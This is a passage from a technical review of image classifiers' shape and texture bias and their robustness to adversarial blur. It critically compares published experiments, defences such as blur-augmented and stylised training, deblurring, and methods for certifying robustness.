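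The last network gave the shape's label more often than the texture's, although it had never trained on stylised images. It was also 5.5 points less accurate on ordinary photographs, which suggests that texture helps in classifying ImageNet images.

Architecture had a much smaller effect. Even models that replace convolution with self-attention had about the same texture bias. Hermann and colleagues also found more shape information in a network's later layers than its answers reflected. A network that answers "elephant" when shown a cat with elephant skin can therefore still hold information about the cat's shape.

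### How much of the preference comes from the test images?

Burgert and colleagues raise three objections to the cue-conflict experiment:

- The transferred texture also carries colours and pieces of contour. A chair "texture", for example, contains parts of chairs.
- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up far more of the picture than the shape does.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

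The objection about the icons applies only to the human results, and nobody seems to have tested it on these images. The control in which people had to ignore the shape doesn't rule it out if participants used the same icons. Burgert and colleagues used written category names in their study, but no cue-conflict images. Icons alone are unlikely to account for the 95.9%, but they may have contributed.

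The background turns out to matter a great deal. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, edited the original cue-conflict images and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them. Multiplying their shape and texture biases by the share of images that matched either cue gives the shares of all images:

| Cue-conflict image | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers |
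|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| Landscape as the background | 55.2% | 32% | 26% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

Removing the texture from only the background changed the same network's strong preference for texture into a preference for shape, partly because a white background also makes the outline stand out. The landscape background is a harder test because it adds clutter, but even there the network's preference was slightly for shape.

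Shrinking the object raises the shape bias further, mostly because the network stops recognising the texture, as the last two columns show. At 25% size, the network's shape bias was at its highest, but it gave the shape's label less often than at full size. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise the ratio for this reason. A network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

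Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial pictures with simple shapes, colours and patterns. When two features conflicted, the networks tended to classify by whichever covered more pixels. When the pixel counts were equal, they showed no general preference for shape, colour or texture. These pictures are much simpler than photographs, but the result is consistent with the effect of the background.

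Another problem is that the cues are often hard to identify. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to name the shape or the texture in such images. Agreement among the participants, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. Some of the human shape bias may therefore come from unclear textures, since people are unlikely to choose a texture they can't identify.

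Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark with 6,000 images, each showing only a shape or only a texture. A network's score on an image is 1 divided by the rank it gives the correct label, so rank 2 earns 1/2. Texture made up 49% of ResNet-50's combined shape and texture score, whereas its texture preference on the cue-conflict images was 77%.

The shapes come from ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as clocks, and the textures from ten others that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. The score therefore measures how well the network recognises good examples of each cue. A different choice of categories could shift the balance, so the score doesn't prove that the network is neutral.

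### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weaken one cue in an ordinary photograph, instead of using images with conflicting cues, and measure how much accuracy remains. They remove global shape by cutting the picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6-by-6 grid. They weaken texture with an edge-preserving bilateral filter and remove colour by converting the picture to greyscale.

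Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs in 16 categories. Each figure below is the accuracy after the change divided by the accuracy before it:

| | Without global shape | Without local shape | With weakened texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
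| EfficientNet | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| ViT (transformer) | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture. Like the CNNs, people lost the most accuracy when small pieces of the image were shuffled, but they lost far less than the basic ResNet-50 did. Modern training more than doubled ResNet-50's score for local shape without changing its architecture. It doesn't help every network, since EfficientNet did no better than the basic ResNet-50.

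The experiment's design may understate how much texture matters in other settings. The researchers mostly chose photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and these probably contain more clues than the network needs. The 16 categories are also easy to tell apart. On ImageNet's full set of 1,000 classes, the average score with weakened texture was only 0.62, still well above the 0.24 for shuffled pieces. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of the classes. Texture was unusually important for some classes, including the Chesapeake Bay retriever and the bath towel. Many dog breeds have similar outlines, so a network plausibly needs their coats to tell them apart.

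The basic ResNet-50 may also have depended less on texture from the start than the network in the cue-conflict experiment. Burgert and colleagues trained the basic ResNet-50 on crops of at least 30% of a photograph, while the usual minimum is 8%, and Hermann and colleagues found that larger crops reduce texture bias.

The results also depend on the scoring rule. A network's answer counted only if its probability was above 0.5. When Burgert and colleagues accepted the most probable category instead, the basic ResNet-50's score for local shape rose from 0.28 to 0.36, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 0.65 to 0.75, almost the human score.

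Networks that classify other kinds of images may rely on different features. On five collections of aerial and satellite images, weakening the texture substantially lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50, and shuffling lowered it less than on everyday photographs. Farmland and housing areas have no characteristic outline, so it makes sense to classify them by surface pattern. A texture attack may therefore work better against a land-cover classifier than the results on everyday photographs suggest. On medical images, colour mattered most in the majority of the collections.

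### Do shuffled pieces separate texture from local shape?

Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their changes weaken a cue but never remove it completely, and that shuffling creates artificial edges that can harm a network. Both problems affect the low score of 0.28, which their main conclusion depends on.

For a picture 224 pixels wide, the 6-by-6 grid gives pieces of about 37 pixels. A pattern survives the shuffle only if it lies entirely within one piece. The table shows what share of all square windows in a picture do so (for simplicity, the picture is 222 pixels wide here, so that the pieces come out even):

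| Window | 3-by-3 grid | 6-by-6 grid |
|---|---|---|
| 9 pixels wide | 86% | 66% |
| 17 pixels wide | 71% | 37% |
| 33 pixels wide | 44% | 2% |

The finer grid leaves most hair-sized patterns intact but breaks nearly everything 33 pixels wide. This includes eyes and wheels, but also the spots of a leopard close to the camera. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the basic ResNet-50 needs more than very fine patterns, but it doesn't show whether the larger structures the network needs are parts of objects or coarse textures.

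The result doesn't rule out a BagNet-like strategy either. A BagNet with 33-pixel patches ignores how the patches are arranged, but almost every patch of the shuffled picture would contain an artificial edge.

Burgert and colleagues tested the effect of these edges by drawing the seams of a shuffled picture onto the original, without moving anything. With an 8-by-8 grid, the seams alone reduced the basic ResNet-50's score to 0.54, and full shuffling reduced it to 0.07. They rightly conclude that the seams can't explain everything. But the seams alone caused about half as much loss as the full shuffle. For ConvNeXtV2, they reduced the score only to 0.91, compared with 0.35 for the full shuffle. Part of the advantage of this newer network may therefore be that it tolerates grid lines, which has little to do with shape. (The seams also interrupt some contours, so even this control isn't clean.)

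Burgert and colleagues also used automatic measures to check how much texture and shape each change leaves. Shuffling the small pieces gets a texture score of 1.00, but this is the maximum, so the score wouldn't reflect any fine detail that the seams add. Shuffling lowers the shape score to 0.18, while the bilateral filter still leaves a texture score of 0.52. If these scores are reliable, shuffling removed about four fifths of the shape and the filter removed only about half of the texture, so it is not surprising that the loss of shape did more damage.

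### A comparison at equal damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct this imbalance. They wanted to compare a loss of shape with a loss of texture that removes as much information about the category. For this, they describe each picture with wavelets, which measure patterns of different sizes in different parts of it, and project these measurements into a space where the 16 categories lie as far apart as possible. Then they compute

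J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage = 1 − J(changed pictures) / J(original pictures)

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.5, for example, the damage is 0.25. The measure doesn't use any of the networks under test.

Jiang and colleagues weakened texture with Gaussian blur and distorted shape by warping the image elastically, which avoids the seams of a shuffled grid. When the two methods damaged the image equally, all five CNNs tested lost more accuracy from the blur than from the warping. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

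But Gaussian blur damages outlines as well as texture, so a network that relied entirely on the contours of small parts would also lose accuracy. Warping bends contours without breaking them, so many eyes and wheels probably stay recognisable. The result could therefore mean that CNNs need sharp local contours more than they need undistorted ones.

The results for individual networks also support this conclusion, at least weakly. ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after a blur of width 2, while the basic ResNet-50 of Burgert and colleagues kept 80% after the edge-preserving bilateral filter. For ConvNeXt, the figures were 64% and 91%. The bilateral filter preserves more texture than the blur, as well as better edges, and the two experiments used different versions of the networks, so one can't attribute the whole difference to edges.

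The damage measure has its own weakness, because Jiang and colleagues fitted the space to the same 800 pictures on which they measured the damage. With up to 512 numbers per picture and so few pictures, some of the separation between categories may come from chance features of those pictures. Almost any change would reduce that part of the separation, whether or not it removed useful information. Three other measures of separation gave broadly similar trends, but they would have the same weakness if they use the same fitted space.

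Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the changes, networks and pictures they chose. They showed that the ranking of shape and texture can flip when the test changes, so the claim that CNNs rely mainly on local shape is less secure than it seems from the figures of 0.28 and 0.80.

### Can a network follow texture without needing it?

The cue-conflict experiment measures which cue a network follows when the cues conflict, while the suppression experiments measure how much accuracy it loses without a cue. Their seemingly contradictory results can therefore both be correct.

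Suppose a network adds up points for each class. In a photograph of a cat, it gives "cat" 3 points for the shape and 4 for the texture. Other classes get at most 2 points from stray details.

| Picture | Points for "cat" | Points for the strongest other class | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 3 + 4 = 7 | 2 | cat |
| Texture smoothed away | 3 | 2 | cat |
| Shape destroyed | 4 | 2 | cat |
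| Elephant skin on the cat | 3 | 4 (elephant) | elephant |

This network still outputs "cat" if either texture or shape is missing, but it follows texture when the two conflict. The reported results can therefore all be true of the same network. Real networks don't simply add points, but ImageNet photographs usually contain several clues to the same class.

The two sides also use the word "texture" differently. Geirhos and colleagues contrast texture with an object's global shape and count a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a contour. Burgert and colleagues would call that contour local shape. The two sides disagree less about global shape. The basic ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when the nine large pieces changed places, so it usually doesn't need the overall outline. People kept 97%, so they didn't need the intact outline on these photographs either.

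For attacks, it matters whether a network needs a cue or only follows it. The success of a blur attack depends on which cues the network needs, but texture replacement can fool a network that follows texture even if it would classify well without it. The masking experiment suggests that texture replacement works best when the attacker can also cover the background, and that repainting only the object would fool a ResNet-50 less often.

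### Shape bias in vision-language models

CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures, came closest to people in the suppression experiment. Burgert and colleagues suggest that captions focus a model on a picture's meaning rather than its surface details. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. DeiT, a transformer trained on ordinary ImageNet labels, scored 0.73 for local shape, only 0.03 below CLIP. CLIP also learned from 400 million pictures, over 300 times as many as in ImageNet's standard set.

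Kim and colleagues tested two families of encoders: OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2, which learns from images without captions. They added a simple classifier to each encoder and trained only that classifier on ImageNet. On their own benchmark, every encoder showed a clear preference for shape, so captions can't be the only source of that preference. On the original cue-conflict images, the OpenCLIP encoders showed no consistent shape preference, so the answer again depends on the test.

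These experiments tested encoders with a fixed list of labels. A complete vision-language model also receives a question in words, which could in principle direct it towards an object's shape or its surface. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility, and Burgert and colleagues cite it as evidence that vision-language models use shape in a more human-like way. If the wording of a question does shift the balance between shape and texture, a figure for such a model's shape bias means little without the prompt that produced it. The success of an attack that changes an object's texture would then also depend on the question, which the attacker may not know in advance.

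## Does training or preprocessing remove the weakness?

Several remedies reduce the errors that blur causes, but none tested so far eliminates them. Training on altered images helps most, though mainly against alterations similar to those used in training. Their results also help to test explanations for the errors. If networks fail because they were trained only on sharp images, adding blurred ones to the training set should help, whereas a network trained to ignore texture should classify blurred images more accurately if the cause is reliance on texture.

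### Training on blurred pictures

In Jang and Tong's experiment, training on Gaussian blur also helped with other kinds of blur, but not with fog, snow or low contrast. Geirhos and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which networks trained on one kind of distortion generally gained no robustness to others. The two findings are consistent if the kinds of blur are similar enough to count as one distortion. All of them weaken fine detail, so training on one also prepares a network for the others.

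Guo and colleagues trained Inception-ResNet-v2 once on 1.1 million ordinary ImageNet pictures and once on 1.3 million, of which 0.2 million were blurred with ABBA, their adversarial motion blur. Training with ABBA also helped against ordinary motion blur, reducing the error rate on the motion-blurred pictures of ImageNet-C from 73.0% to 53.2%.

They say this strongly demonstrates what ABBA can do for robustness, but they report no comparison with a network trained on 200,000 pictures with ordinary motion blur. Such a network would probably have improved too, given Jang and Tong's results. The experiment therefore supports training on blur in general, but provides little evidence about whether adversarial blur works better. It also doesn't show whether the retrained network would resist a new ABBA attack.

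### Training on pictures without useful texture

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet to test whether a network could learn to rely on shape. They used a style-transfer program to give every ImageNet picture the texture of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur might get the brushwork of a seascape, so its texture would no longer help to identify it.

Stylized-ImageNet pictures seem to lack useful local texture. A BagNet that uses only patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the correct label among its top five for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures. When trained and tested on Stylized-ImageNet instead, it did so for only 10.0%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0%.

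Training on Stylized-ImageNet raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%. A different style-transfer program had made those test images, so the network hadn't just learned the quirks of one program. The effect on blur was mixed. In the table, the corruption columns give errors as a percentage of AlexNet's, so lower is better:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on sharp pictures | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom | All 15 corruptions |
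|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 74.7 | 88.6 | 78.0 | 79.9 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 88.8 | 85.0 | 79.7 | 90.9 | 77.3 |
| Both together | 74.6% | 69.6 | 81.9 | 69.4 | 80.5 | 69.3 |
| Both together, then ImageNet alone | 76.7% | 71.7 | 86.0 | 74.0 | 79.7 | 73.8 |

The network trained only on stylised pictures made more errors than the ordinary one on three of the four blurs. Much of the difference is because it was worse at recognising photographs, even sharp ones. Its score for defocus blur, which is its error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's, is 14.1 higher than the ordinary network's. AlexNet's error rate can't exceed 100%, so the gap in error rates is at most 14.1 percentage points, less than the 16-point gap on sharp pictures.

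In a separate test with 16 categories, however, stylised training made the network more susceptible to one distortion, blur. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that paintings contain too much fine detail and that the network learned to rely on sharp edges. This is plausible because blur damages edges as well as texture.

Training on both collections together gave the best results. Errors fell on three of the four blurs and hardly changed on zoom blur, but accuracy on sharp pictures dropped by 1.5 points. Further training on ImageNet alone restored that accuracy but lost about half of the gain on motion blur. Jang and Tong's laboratory had seen a similar loss when training ended with only sharp pictures.

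### Is shape bias the reason?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the improvement to shape, because an object's outline stays relatively stable when noise or snow disturbs its surface. But stylised training also shows the network far more varied pictures, and variety alone might help. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the effects of shape and variety by training networks on edge maps, white-on-black contour drawings that show an object's shape without texture or variety of style.

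They used 20 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18. Except for the network that only ever saw ordinary photographs, training had two stages, one on the special pictures and one that mixed in ordinary photographs. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on unaltered photographs. Mummadi and colleagues then counted how often each network chose the shape's or the texture's label on 100 cue-conflict images, and measured its average accuracy over the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C:

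| Special training pictures | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps gave four times as many shape answers as the ordinary one but was slightly less accurate on corrupted pictures. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers. Across the six networks, there is almost no correlation between shape answers and accuracy (−0.04). Stylisation predicts robustness much better. All four networks trained on stylised pictures scored above 71%, and the other two scored below 65%.

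The second stage of training favoured stylised photographs over edge maps. Mummadi and colleagues gave errors on edge maps only a hundredth of the weight of errors on photographs, because a higher weight lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures, but they kept stylised photographs at full weight. This difference can't explain why the network that trained on edge maps first and stylised photographs second was less robust than the one that used stylised photographs throughout, since both used them at full weight in the second stage. The less robust network also had the stronger shape bias.

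The same pair ranked in the same order with 200 classes (47.7% against 52.4%) and in ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. Styles taken from other training photographs worked nearly as well as those from paintings. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes the network robust and that shape bias is a by-product. Their results show convincingly that a strong shape bias isn't enough for robustness, but don't rule out that it helps a little when training is also varied.

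For Gaussian blur alone, training on edge maps raised accuracy only from 43.0% to 44.5%, since contours are unreliable under blur.

Mummadi and colleagues also retrained the ordinary network on images with Gaussian blur, keeping its convolutional filters frozen and changing only the scale and shift that each normalisation layer applies to its responses. Accuracy on that blur rose from 43.0% to 77.3%, more than three quarters of the way back to 87%.

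Re-estimating the normalisation statistics recovered less than a third of the loss, but that figure was an average over many corruptions and 1,000 classes. Retraining with labelled blurred pictures is also a stronger intervention. It can correct responses that have become too weak and give more influence to coarse features that the network had mostly ignored. Filters learned from mostly sharp photographs already pick up enough information to recognise most of these blurred objects, but the network doesn't use it well until its training includes blur.

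### Training against the worst change a viewer would hardly notice

In adversarial training, an attack alters the training pictures at every step and the network learns to classify the altered versions. Training against one attack often gives little protection against another. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* tries to cover many attacks at once by limiting how different a picture looks, as LPIPS measures it, instead of limiting the type of change. The training looks for network weights that minimise

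average of [the largest J(x*, y) over all x* with LPIPS(x, x*) ≤ ε]

where x is a training picture, x* an altered version and y the correct label. No program can find the largest loss exactly, so the attack searches for it with gradients and pays a penalty whenever the distance exceeds ε.

The experiments used ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and tested it with five attacks that were not part of the perceptual training. Two add noise, one alters the picture's JPEG coding, one shifts pixels slightly and one changes colours. The table shows how many pictures the networks still classified correctly:

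| Training | No attack | Shifted pixels | Changed colours | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Against noise with a limited L2 norm | 75.3% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| Perceptual | 72.6% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The last column counts only pictures that the network classified correctly under all five attacks. Perceptual training more than doubled this share but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 16.5 percentage points. An attack that uses the LPIPS limit directly still reduced the perceptually trained network's accuracy to 2.4%. In a human study, people noticed that attack's changes only 27% of the time at the same strength.

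None of the five attacks used blur, but the paper gives results for the ordinary blurs in ImageNet-C. The score counts only the errors that blur adds, relative to AlexNet. The ordinary network scored 0.57, and the perceptually trained network scored 0.36, the same as the network trained on noise.

Even the improvement from 0.57 to 0.36 probably doesn't mean higher accuracy on blurred pictures, because the perceptually trained network starts 16.5 points lower on sharp ones. The improvement would offset that gap only if AlexNet lost about 79 points to blur (16.5 / 0.21), averaged over mild and severe levels, which is hardly possible. On CIFAR-10, the score fell from 1.57 to 0.30 and the break-even loss is only about 10 points, so the training may help there.

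Perceptual training also targets changes that viewers hardly notice. A blur can be obvious and still count as adversarial under the same-label definition, and such a blur may lie well outside the LPIPS limit.

### Can a program remove the blur first?

A defender can try to restore the picture before it reaches the classifier. Guo and colleagues tested DeblurGANv2, a neural network that sharpens blurred photographs, on ABBA and on "normal" motion blur, which weights all the shifted copies equally. With 15 to 35 copies, DeblurGANv2 usually cut the success rate of normal blur by more than half. It always cut ABBA's by a smaller share, and this share shrank as the number of copies grew. The difference between the two kinds of blur was much smaller with DeblurGAN, an older version.

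They also retrained DeblurGANv2 on pictures with ABBA blur. All the attacks in this table come from Inception-v3:

| Blur | Deblurring | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | none | 36.4% | 20.8% | 18.5% |
| Normal | DeblurGANv2 | 15.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Normal | retrained DeblurGANv2 | 26.4% | 18.1% | 13.7% |
| ABBA | none | 65.3% | 31.1% | 30.0% |
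| ABBA | DeblurGANv2 | 31.4% | 24.2% | 18.4% |
| ABBA | retrained DeblurGANv2 | 22.9% | 22.5% | 16.8% |

DeblurGANv2 was trained on ordinary motion blur, made by averaging neighbouring video frames with equal weights, so it learned to shrink streaks back to dots. Uneven weights such as 0.6, 0, 0, 0 and 0.4 turn a moving dot into two separate dots, which leaves no streak for it to shrink.

The same thing shows up when a picture is described as a sum of striped patterns. Equal weights over five pixels leave 20% of the contrast of stripes with a period of 4 pixels. The uneven weights leave all of it, because the two copies lie exactly one period apart. A simple program that had only learned to reverse the equal weights would amplify these stripes fivefold, even though the uneven weights had not weakened them. DeblurGANv2 is more flexible, but it still has to infer from the picture which blur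 was applied.

Retraining DeblurGANv2 helped against ABBA but made it worse at removing normal blur. The success rate of normal blur attacks on Inception-v3 after deblurring rose from 15.2% to 26.4%. Guo and colleagues call the retraining promising and do not discuss this loss. An attacker who can choose between the two kinds of blur would succeed 31.4% of the time against the original version and 26.4% against the retrained one, so retraining lowers the attacker's best success rate by five percentage points. Training DeblurGANv2 on both kinds of blur might do better.

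These figures are also for an attacker who doesn't know about the deblurring. DeblurGANv2 is a neural network, so an attacker with access to it could compute gradients through both it and the classifier to look for a blur that still fools the classifier after deblurring. Such an attacker would probably succeed more often.

### Defences against noise

Other preprocessing steps are designed to disrupt added noise, and blur tends to survive them. One defence in Guo and colleagues' comparison randomly resizes each picture and pads it with a border. ABBA fooled this defence on 36.7% of the pictures and the noise attack MI-FGSM on 8.7%, although MI-FGSM was more successful on the undefended Inception-v4. The network used with this defence may account for part of the difference. Still, resizing disrupts the exact pixel values and positions that noise depends on, but leaves blurred outlines blurred.

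Random changes of this kind have become popular again for vision-language models. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, applied strong random transformations to images just before an ordinary model processed them. Under attack, the model's performance rose from near zero to about the level of models with robust training. The attacker knew the model but not the transformations, and the attacks added noise rather than blur, so the result gives little reason to expect the same protection against blur.

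Smoothing, another common way to remove noise, can even help a blur attack. Two Gaussian blurs in a row act like one wider blur, whose width is

√(s₁² + s₂²)

If an attacker blurs a picture with a width of 2 pixels and the defender then smooths it with a width of 1.5, the classifier receives a picture with a blur width of 2.5. Stripes with a period of 8 pixels keep 29% of their original contrast after the attack, but only 15% after the defence. A classifier trained on smoothed pictures may tolerate this, but one trained only on sharp pictures probably won't.

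### Guarantees over a range of blurs

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is robust, because a better attack might succeed. Verification methods try to prove that no blur within a stated range changes the network's label for a given image.

Testing a network on every possible blur of a picture is easy when there are few of them. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) considers filters that replace each pixel with the average of a square around it. The side of the square is a whole number of pixels and cannot exceed the side of the picture, so a 224 by 224 pixel picture has only 223 possible blurs, from 2 by 2 upwards. One can run any network on all of them, but this method does not work for a blur whose width or weights can vary continuously.

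For Gaussian blur, *TSS* (2020) describes a new classifier built around the existing network. It blurs many copies of the picture, each by a random amount, and returns the label the network gives most often. The certificate depends on how often the top label and the runner-up occur, and on how the method draws the random amounts.

A simple case shows why this gives a guarantee. Measure a blur by the square of its width, t = s², so that the amounts of two successive blurs add up. Let the classifier draw t evenly from 0 to T, and let p be the share of draws in which the network gives the top label. If an attacker has already blurred the picture by an amount a, the network now receives total amounts from a to T + a. Most of this range is the same as before. At worst, every draw between 0 and a had given the top label and every new one between T and T + a gives another label, so the share falls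 to p − a/T. The top label keeps its majority as long as

a < T × (p − 1/2)

With T = 36 (blurs of up to 6 pixels) and p = 0.9, the answer is guaranteed not to change for a up to 14.4, a blur of about 3.8 pixels. The proof makes no assumptions about the network's size or structure. But p is high only if the network recognises heavily blurred pictures, so a network trained on sharp ones would rarely get a useful certificate. In practice, p also has to be estimated from a limited number of draws, so the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

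Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier is guaranteed to label correctly under any blur in a stated range. The true accuracy under the worst blur in that range is at least this high, and no higher than the accuracy measured under an attack that stays within the range.

The certificate applies only to the kind of blur in the proof. It would not cover Zhao and Li's truncated Gaussian, because applying two such kernels in a row doesn't produce the same result as applying a third of that type. Rounding the pixels to 256 brightness levels also makes the addition of blurs slightly inexact. Motion blur would need its own certificate.

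A different approach calculates bounds on the network's responses without any randomness. It suits blurs that a single number t can describe in a simple way, such as a mixture of the original picture and a blurred one:

x*(t) = (1 − t) × original + t × blurred, with t between 0 and 1

Each pixel now changes linearly with t, so a verification program can treat the blur as an extra layer in front of the network. Brückner and Lomuscio use such parameterised kernels to bound a network's output over a range of blurs. For the sharp edge between three black and three white pixels, the edge filter's response was 1 before the blur and 2/3 after it, so for any t between 0 and 1 it lies between 2/3 and 1. Subtracting 0.5 leaves a value between 1/6 and 1/2. The program calculates such ranges through all the layers. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score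 of every other class, no mixture in the range can change the label.

The ranges grow too wide. If a later unit subtracts one edge response from another and both equal 1 − t/3, the true difference is always 0, but a program that tracks only the two ranges has to allow for anything from −1/3 to 1/3. Over many layers, this can make a proof fail even when the network is robust. Splitting t into smaller intervals narrows the ranges but takes more computing time. The mixture also differs from a gradually widening Gaussian, since half of the original plus half of a heavily blurred copy looks like a sharp picture with a haze around it.

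Real cameras rarely blur in straight lines. *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study, addresses this problem for a neural network that detects wildfires. The sensor's manufacturer supplied a formula for its blur, but the formula contains operations that current verification programs can't easily handle. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate the formula. This network takes four numbers (two for the target's position, one for the spread of the blur and one for the target's brightness) and produces the blurred patch. They placed it in front of the detector and verified the two networks as one.

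The researchers consider the imitation's error negligible compared with the sensor's own noise. Strictly speaking, though, a proof about the combined network covers the imitated blur. It also covers the real blur only if the error stays small for every combination of the four numbers, which the researchers' training samples can't establish on their own.

Nobody seems to have tried to prove a classifier robust to ABBA's tuned weights. For a fixed movement, an ABBA picture is a weighted sum of fixed copies, so each pixel changes linearly with each weight, and the method of carrying ranges through the layers would apply in principle. But 15 copies with separate weights for object and background would give 28 free weights instead of a single t, and the ranges would probably become too wide to prove anything.
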